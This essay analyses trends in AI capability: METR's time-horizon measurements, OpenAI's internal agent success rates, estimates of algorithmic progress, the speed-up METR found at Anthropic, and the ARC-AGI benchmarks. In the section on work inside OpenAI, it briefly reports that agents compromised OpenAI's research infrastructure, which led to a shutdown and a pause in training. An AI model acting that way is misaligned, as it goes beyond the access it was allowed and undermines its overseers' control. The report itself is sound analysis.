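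Longer tasks are expensive to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off to do it. METR added no models to the published series after Mythos, so the series leaves out GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others. In November, METR moved to the longer tasks of Kinniment and colleagues.

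The new collection should help with the shortage of long tasks, but joining it to the old series adds another source of error, as the change of tasks in January did. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer, and estimated lengths are less reliable than timed ones. By METR's analysis, 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

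### Tidy tasks and messy ones

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. A computer has to be able to score every task, so the tasks rarely call for judgement. They involve no other people or agents, and in few of them does a single mistake have serious consequences. METR had rated its tasks for messiness, and on the messier half no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

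He also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR had 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks that supply most of the chart's range, about three per task. It recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. Solutions to some tasks are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

METR has partly answered the last point. In the March study, leaving out tasks whose text and solutions METR had published changed most 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The large exception was Opus 4.6. Its higher estimate came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. This check would not catch every solution that others had put online.

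The objection about pay is weaker, because METR also gave bonuses for speed. If people still took 50% longer than necessary on every task, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be correct. A bias could distort the doubling time only if it varied with task length.

Messiness is a more serious problem. METR agrees that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

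### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how often their agents succeed at tasks that researchers actually need done. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from benchmarks give roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

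Those extrapolations use the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was about 4 hours, for Mythos, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. So about a factor of two in the 33-fold gap depends on extrapolating METR's measurements to newer models.

The two sides also count human hours differently. METR's times come from people new to the task, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the gap could shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, and unclear instructions or faulty tools could explain much of the rest.

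For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention rate supports Naam's view that such descriptions are a poor guide to unaided work.

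A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. But a constant gap of any size would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam recognises this, and his more important claim is that the gap is widening.

The success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough test. They rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If we treat each band as a single length in its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of METR's type can pass through both points for each month. The second row of the table assumes that 15% of tasks were impossible because they were ambiguous or a tool was broken. Naam adjusts for the same problem, but the 15% is only an illustration.

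| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Every assignment was possible | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
| 15% were impossible | 1 hour 5 minutes to 3 hours 31 minutes | 17 to 34 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months in the first row and every four in the second, which is close to METR's recent pace. The 80% horizon grows by only 30% in the first row but doubles in the second. Impossible assignments have such a large effect because, when only 85% of assignments are possible, an agent must complete 94% of those to reach 80% overall. The adjustment can therefore change the horizon's growth rate as well as its level.

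These 80% figures are also fragile because they are much shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% horizon in the first row would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. Naam used OpenAI's monthly charts, which divide tasks into several lengths, and writes that his overall conclusions change little under different adjustments.

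A weaker form of his claim about growth still holds. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the five-point rule, that should have nearly quadrupled the 80% horizon between March and October, but neither row shows an increase close to that. At 50% success, however, real work seems to have kept up reasonably well with the benchmarks.

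Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could raise or lower these figures. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Its agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. If researchers went from assigning these two tasks equally to assigning 30% monitoring and 70% coding, overall success would fall from 52% to 41% even if the agents stayed the same.

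The slow growth that Naam finds between June and October also coincides with disruptions at OpenAI. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused RL on its latest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted work with its new Astra model to more secure environments. OpenAI does not say whether these measures kept stronger agents from its researchers, but a four-month period with such interruptions is a weak basis for estimating a growth rate.

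## How much progress comes from computing power, from new methods and from AI's own research?

A trendline combines the effects of everything developers do to improve their models. To separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods, researchers ask how much computing power an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

### Effective compute

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later it spends four times as much compute on a new model, and in the meantime its researchers have found methods that reach any given performance with a third of the compute. The new model is then as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 12 × 10²⁵ operations. That number is the new model's effective compute:

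effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The extra spending accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56% of the gain, and the better methods for 44%. If the methods had become six times as efficient instead of three times, effective compute would have risen 24-fold, with spending accounting for 44% of the gain and methods for 56%. A twofold error in the efficiency estimate can therefore change which factor looks more important.

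Published estimates differ by more than that.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 8 months (2 to 22) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | The most compute-efficient models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

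For the standard historical estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results and fitted a scaling law similar to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They added a term for the calendar year, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in a later model. The interval around their estimate is so wide that the data barely distinguish slow progress from very fast. They also found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods over the period.

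Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), replaces the loss with a capability scale that combines many benchmarks, as the ECI does, so the estimate can include gains from RL and other later stages of training. According to Epoch AI's summary, the analysis combines the capability trend with data on training compute and attributes to software any improvement that the extra compute can't explain. It estimates that each year developers need about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

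The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It looks at models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model had needed. This measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, which may be much faster than progress at the frontier. A reader of the forum version objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If the starting point is unusually inefficient, the next model to match it will seem like a large advance. The sixfold estimate is more relevant to what drives progress in the leading models.

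Outsiders' estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on figures for training compute, which are often themselves estimated, as in MIRI's analysis. If outsiders overestimate compute by the same factor every year, they still get the right rate of progress in methods. But if that factor has been growing, compute grew more slowly than they thought, and methods must have improved faster than they estimated.

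Compute also affects how fast methods improve. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a chip shortage could slow how quickly they discover methods as well as the training of the final model.

### A few large discoveries or many small ones?

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They started from an estimate, derived from the work of Ho and colleagues, that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes one component from a working system and measures how much worse it gets. In small models, all the innovations they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the literature that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, which left a factor of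 at least 220 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated some of the comparisons at several model sizes. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that processes text one piece after another, grew with the amount of compute. When they extrapolated this growing advantage to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

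One invention can have such different effects because its advantage can grow with compute. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.05 for transformers and as C^−0.04 for LSTMs, where C is compute measured in units of the amount at which the two designs perform equally well. To match a transformer trained with C units, an LSTM needs C^(0.05/0.04), or C^1.25, which is C^0.25 times as much compute. A transformer trained with 10,000 units therefore needs a tenth of the compute that an LSTM would need to match it, and one trained with 100 million units needs a hundredth. These exponents are only illustrative, but the calculation shows why an experiment on small models can miss most of what an invention contributes to large ones.

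If compute grows fivefold a year in this example, the transformer's advantage grows by about 50% a year without any new discovery. An analyst who compares each year's best models with the old design would record this as steady algorithmic progress. A single discovery can therefore look like a long series of them, and its contribution would stop growing if developers stopped increasing their compute.

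The extrapolation is the weak point, because nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a leading 2023 model. The estimate of the transformer's advantage at that scale depends on extending two fitted curves far beyond the experiments. The remaining gap, about a factor of three, is small by comparison.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum article that draws on Gundlach and colleagues, identifies one other large correction. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation on how to divide compute between model size and data until Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022. The revision mattered a great deal, even though it changed only how developers used an existing design.

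At a small fixed scale, progress can look much more gradual. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold speed-up, in 82 documented steps. The average step made training about 4.4% faster. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

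Two features of the contest may help explain its 33-fold gain in about two years, despite the finding that small models gained less than 100-fold in eleven. The contest measures running time, so contestants can win by making better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations. They can also tune everything to one small task, and the resulting gains may not carry over to other models. Together, the two results suggest that progress comes from many small improvements around a few discoveries that become more valuable as developers scale up.

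### What a past trendline already contains

If a model's capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute, the trend has a simple formula:

points per year = k · (log c + log m)

Here c is the factor by which training compute grows each year, m is the factor by which methods become more efficient each year, and k converts the logarithm into points on an index. If c is 4 and m is 6, as in the second example above, better methods account for 56% of the slope. If methods stopped improving and compute kept growing at the same rate, progress would continue at 44% of its former pace.

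Extending a past trendline therefore assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries at about the past rate, so it isn't a forecast of what today's methods could do with more compute. A line fitted to data through 2024, for example, already includes the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster who extends that line and then adds an allowance for breakthroughs counts them twice, unless she expects future breakthroughs to be larger or more frequent than past ones.

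Researchers have been replacing and improving methods throughout the period that the trend line covers, so the limits of current methods will not necessarily end the trend by themselves.

The formula treats c and m as independent, but they probably are not. If the value of an invention grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, then slower growth in compute also reduces m. It would reduce m further if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. A slowdown in spending could therefore flatten the trend by more than its 44% share suggests.

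AI systems that help with research could push m in the other direction by making discoveries come faster than in the past. The old trendline would then be too low.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on this possibility comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The acceleration that Epoch AI found dates from 2024, when reasoning models appeared. METR asked whether Anthropic had sped up again and whether AI was the reason. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it did not try the unreleased models itself.

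METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 for its latest small model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

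Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models for the fit. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The ratio depends on these assumptions because the index's unit is arbitrary. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points per year, and spacing the points differently can change the ratio.

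METR's overall judgement, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, also relies on other internal evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the judgement. Readers can't check much of that evidence because of Anthropic's redactions, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw what was redacted were unsure how to combine it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His agreement adds some support,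 but he has seen the same evidence as METR and is not a second independent observer.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which makes the result more surprising. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, as in the illustration above, effective compute rises 24-fold. To raise that pace by a factor of 1.9 with no change in compute growth, methods would have to improve about 100-fold a year. Anthropic's true figures may be quite different, but progress in methods would still have to accelerate by more than overall progress did.

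METR had reasons in advance to doubt such a large change. It wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to increase a great deal to make up the difference. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints this part of METR's report in German.

### How much did AI contribute?

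METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading of that figure, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR attributes a larger share of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes.

Staff reports are the most dramatic evidence but among the weakest. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The interviews better show what changed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with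 AI they now try far more ideas.

Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who led METR's first time-horizon paper, infers from the same figure that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

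One standard economic model shows how much depends on the assumptions:

research output = (code)^s · (other work)^(1 − s)

The exponent s represents how important coding is to research. If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises 2.8-fold when s is 1/2, but only 1.7-fold when s is 1/4. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles even when s is 1/2.

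More output per researcher does not speed up the company by the same factor. As Brinsa points out, an experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. A twofold gain for the company could therefore accompany a twelvefold gain in personal productivity or a much smaller one.

Anthropic's August risk report gave an estimate close to METR's. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed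 that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

So far, AI seems to have contributed mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR this, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. An earlier METR experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model faster, is consistent with this. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

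That test started at a point where easy improvements were scarce, and it did not include the models behind Anthropic's October figures. It is evidence that agents could not run a research programme alone earlier in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit to researchers who choose the ideas themselves and leave the programming to AI.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, lists several possible reasons for Claude Mythos Preview's unexpectedly high scores. The jump might have been a fluke. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or it might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model.

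*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that a jump caused by extra compute could be temporary, since later models might return to the usual trend. Anthropic's figures seemed to support this at first. Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the line through earlier Claude models, but the next model, Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above it. The unreleased models that METR added now make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, and METR's finding on compute removes the most obvious temporary cause.

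Part of the speed-up could still come from Anthropic catching up with other developers. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A company that is behind can improve faster than the field by adopting methods others have found, but only until it reaches the front. Claude Fable 5 held the public record on the ECI by June 2026, so catching up better explains progress before then than the results of the unreleased models from July to October.

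The estimate of 1.9 may also be too high because METR compares the recent pace with the period before October 2025, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical baseline were 25% faster, the estimate would fall to about 1.5. The index may also overstate the speed-up because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. However, METR also lists evidence that the speed-up could be larger, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and cases where the AECI grew more slowly than the models' practical effects.

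The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest that growth in spending and other inputs, rather than AI's own contribution, could explain the progress. METR's interviews offer some support for this, as one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't answer the objection, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or give its staff more chips for experiments.

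These inputs were presumably growing before October 2025 too, so they could explain an acceleration only if they had started growing faster or if the effects of earlier hiring had begun to show. METR had data on headcount and on compute in many areas, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because so much of the evidence is redacted, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

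The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic's spending on running AI agents both adds to research spending and pays for research done by AI. An economist who counts it as an ordinary input will attribute less of the progress to AI than METR does, even if they agree on every figure.

The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any split between its causes, and 1.4 is a safer estimate for the field than 1.9. Later results should help show which cause mattered most. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its pace should fall back towards that of its rivals now that it leads. If hiring was the main cause, the speedup should fade once the workforce grows more slowly. If AI assistance was the main cause, other companies with comparable models should also speed up.

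## What would count as evidence for a new paradigm?

Progress can speed up because someone found a new kind of method, because companies spent more, or because many small refinements arrived together. A chart of capability against time can look the same in all three cases, so the best evidence for a new paradigm comes from comparing the methods.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using it to mean, roughly, an exemplary achievement and the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community builds around it. In his sense, a new paradigm replaces the old one, and supporters of the two may disagree even about which problems matter. The move from hand-written rules to networks that learn from data came close to such a replacement, but adding RL to a pre-trained transformer does not, because the developer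 keeps the transformer, the pre-training and most of the benchmarks. It is easier to test for a paradigm in the looser sense of a method that turns resources into capability in a new way.

### Five tests that a method can fail

The most direct test is to give the old method the same resources as the new one. If the old method catches up, the gain came from the resources. The comparison has to match training compute and data, the compute a model uses to answer, and the number of attempts it gets. A developer can run this test as soon as the new method works, but outsiders often can't, because companies keep their budgets secret. The test can also lead researchers to reject a method before it has matured. Copernicus's astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and neural networks performed worse than simpler techniques on many tasks until researchers had the data and chips to train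 large ones.

A new paradigm should also change the slope or the ceiling of the performance curve. Suppose the avoidable loss under the old method is A·C^(−α), where C is compute. A refinement that makes compute m times as effective lowers this loss to A·(m·C)^(−α). On logarithmic axes the two curves are parallel lines, so the refinement saves the same share of compute at every scale. If compute grows fourfold a year, a one-time tenfold saving equals log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7, years of growth. A method with a larger α changes the slope, so its advantage grows as C rises.

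Separating these cases requires comparisons at more than one scale. If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at one scale and by the same factor with 100 times the compute, it is probably a refinement. If the factor grows to ten, the slope has changed. Researchers can check this early on small models, but they usually don't learn the answer for leading models until years later. Ceilings take even longer to establish, since a change that raises the ceiling of an RL run can make it slower at first.

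Another sign is that developers can improve capability with a resource they previously couldn't use. Astral Codex Ten describes past paradigms as what allowed scaling to continue once an older method no longer converted scale into results efficiently. A developer can test this by increasing the new resource tenfold, then tenfold again. If the second increase adds almost nothing, the method has given a one-off gain.

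A new paradigm may also bring progress on tasks where several generations of larger models made none. Such progress is easy to see at the time, but someone who searches hundreds of benchmarks afterwards will find a few where scores jumped. The evidence is much stronger if people chose the task in advance and kept its questions private.

Finally, rival laboratories should be able to reproduce the gain. If they can, the gain didn't depend on one company's data or on tuning to a particular test. Replication takes months at least, and it is most informative when the method is public, because a rival that only matches the scores may have found a different way to get them.

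### Four advances compared

| Test | Transformer (2017) | RLHF (2022) | Reasoning models (2024) | Large agent teams (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method falls behind on equal resources | Yes | Yes for users' preferences, hardly for exam scores | Probably, but many changes came together | Unknown |
| Slope or ceiling changes | Slope, partly by extrapolation | Little sign of it | Steeper trend in mathematics and programming | Unknown |
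| New resource to scale | Much larger training runs | People's judgements of answers | RL compute and longer answers | Number of agents |
| Flat tasks move | Yes, once models were large | Following instructions | Yes | Possibly, on very long projects |
| Rivals reproduce it | Yes | Yes | Yes, within months | Too early to judge |

The transformer passed some of these tests immediately. In 2017 its inventors at Google reported better translations than earlier systems, using a fraction of the training compute, and within about a year both Google and OpenAI had built language models on it. Researchers took much longer to find the change of slope. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that LSTMs matched transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, and in 2025 Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A forecaster in 2017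 could have known that the transformer translated better than earlier systems, but not how much better it would become with a million times more compute.

RLHF is harder to classify. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. RLHF was a large advance if capability means whatever people can get out of a model, but if it means what the model can do at all, RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. It looks like a refinement with a very large commercial effect, although Scott Alexander includes it in his list of landmarks.

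Of the developments since the transformer, reasoning models have the best claim to be a new paradigm. They gave developers two new ways to use compute, and within six months of OpenAI's first one, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own. DeepSeek also published its method. Epoch AI's two-line fit is consistent with a change of slope, although it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes in the same months. Reasoning models are still transformers that predict one token after another, so they don't qualify if a new paradigm has to replace the transformer.

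Large teams of agents may add another resource. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the size of the team mattered, because the account includes no run in which a single agent or a small team had the same number of tokens.

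The number of agents is also a useful resource only as far as the work can be divided. If a share p of a job can be split evenly among n agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, is 95%, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are less than 20 times as fast. If agents learn to divide up work that now has to happen in sequence, p rises and so does the maximum speedup. A convincing test would vary the number of agents at a fixed budget and measure the quality of the result as well as the time taken.

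### ARC-AGI and the arrival of o3

The best-known example of a task on which scores stayed flat and then began to rise is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in each puzzle, so memorised answers help little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

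In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a latest cost estimate of about $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the expensive one. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. The extra compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. This improvement was expensive, but it is evidence that the new resource, compute used per puzzle, can raise scores over more than two orders of magnitude.

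Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models "memorize, fetch, apply," meaning that they store many small procedures and retrieve whichever one a question calls for, but can't assemble a new one for a new kind of problem. He thought o3 could, and speculated that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning until it found one that solved the puzzle. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. He was more confident that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 such scores.

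That last claim is a prediction about the equal-resources test, and the evidence for it is mixed. Plain language models had indeed scored near zero even as they grew larger, but Chollet noted that simple programs that tried many possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the competition's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, before o3 appeared. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and test them on the examples, which brought the score above 40%. So giving an older model more attempts and a way to check them could cover a good part of the distance between 5% and 75.7%. RL for reasoning built much of that search into the model, where it could also help with other tasks.

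The December result also overstated what customers would get. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, it scored no more than 3%. Even so, general-purpose models had gone from solving 5% of the original puzzles to about half within a year, and other companies' reasoning models followed. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

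| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7–87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 41–53% | 3% or less | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
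| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 81.2% |

The two older tests no longer separate the best models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles with open-source systems that run offline. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24% a year before. High scores are also weaker evidence of general reasoning than they used to be. ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 using the puzzles' colour code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, a strong sign that the model had seen similar puzzles in training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles but has no general knowledge and is no use for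 other tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at first. Nine months later, the best score in the standard set-up was 81.2%. This rise was as steep as the one seen with o3, but no developer had announced a method comparable to RL for reasoning.

The scoring is part of the explanation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is the number of actions a human took divided by the number the model took, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that completes every level with five times as many actions as a person scores 4%. Halving its actions raises the score to 16%, and halving them again raises it to 64%. Steady gains in efficiency therefore barely change the score for a long time,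 then raise it sharply enough to look like a breakthrough.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up because the harness discarded its reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reports a tripling, so the two figures may not come from exactly the same test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

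Developers may also have trained for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar games, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires a new paradigm.

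When scores on a task start to rise after staying flat, that is therefore a reason to look closer. In o3's case, there was also a new resource to scale, and rivals successfully imitated the approach. The ARC-AGI-3 scores have neither kind of support so far. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas, and its results will need the same checks.

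### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimates that, on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos improved on Opus 4.6 by about as much as earlier Claude models had improved in six months. But when the same scores are converted to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos is roughly on the industry-wide trend.

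Anthropic looked for a bend in the trend by splitting it at an earlier model, fitting a line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The later slope was 1.86 times as steep when the split was at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as steep when it was at Opus 4.6. Those two models came out less than three months apart, so the size of the acceleration depended almost entirely on the choice of split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, adds that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, which made that model's score less certain.

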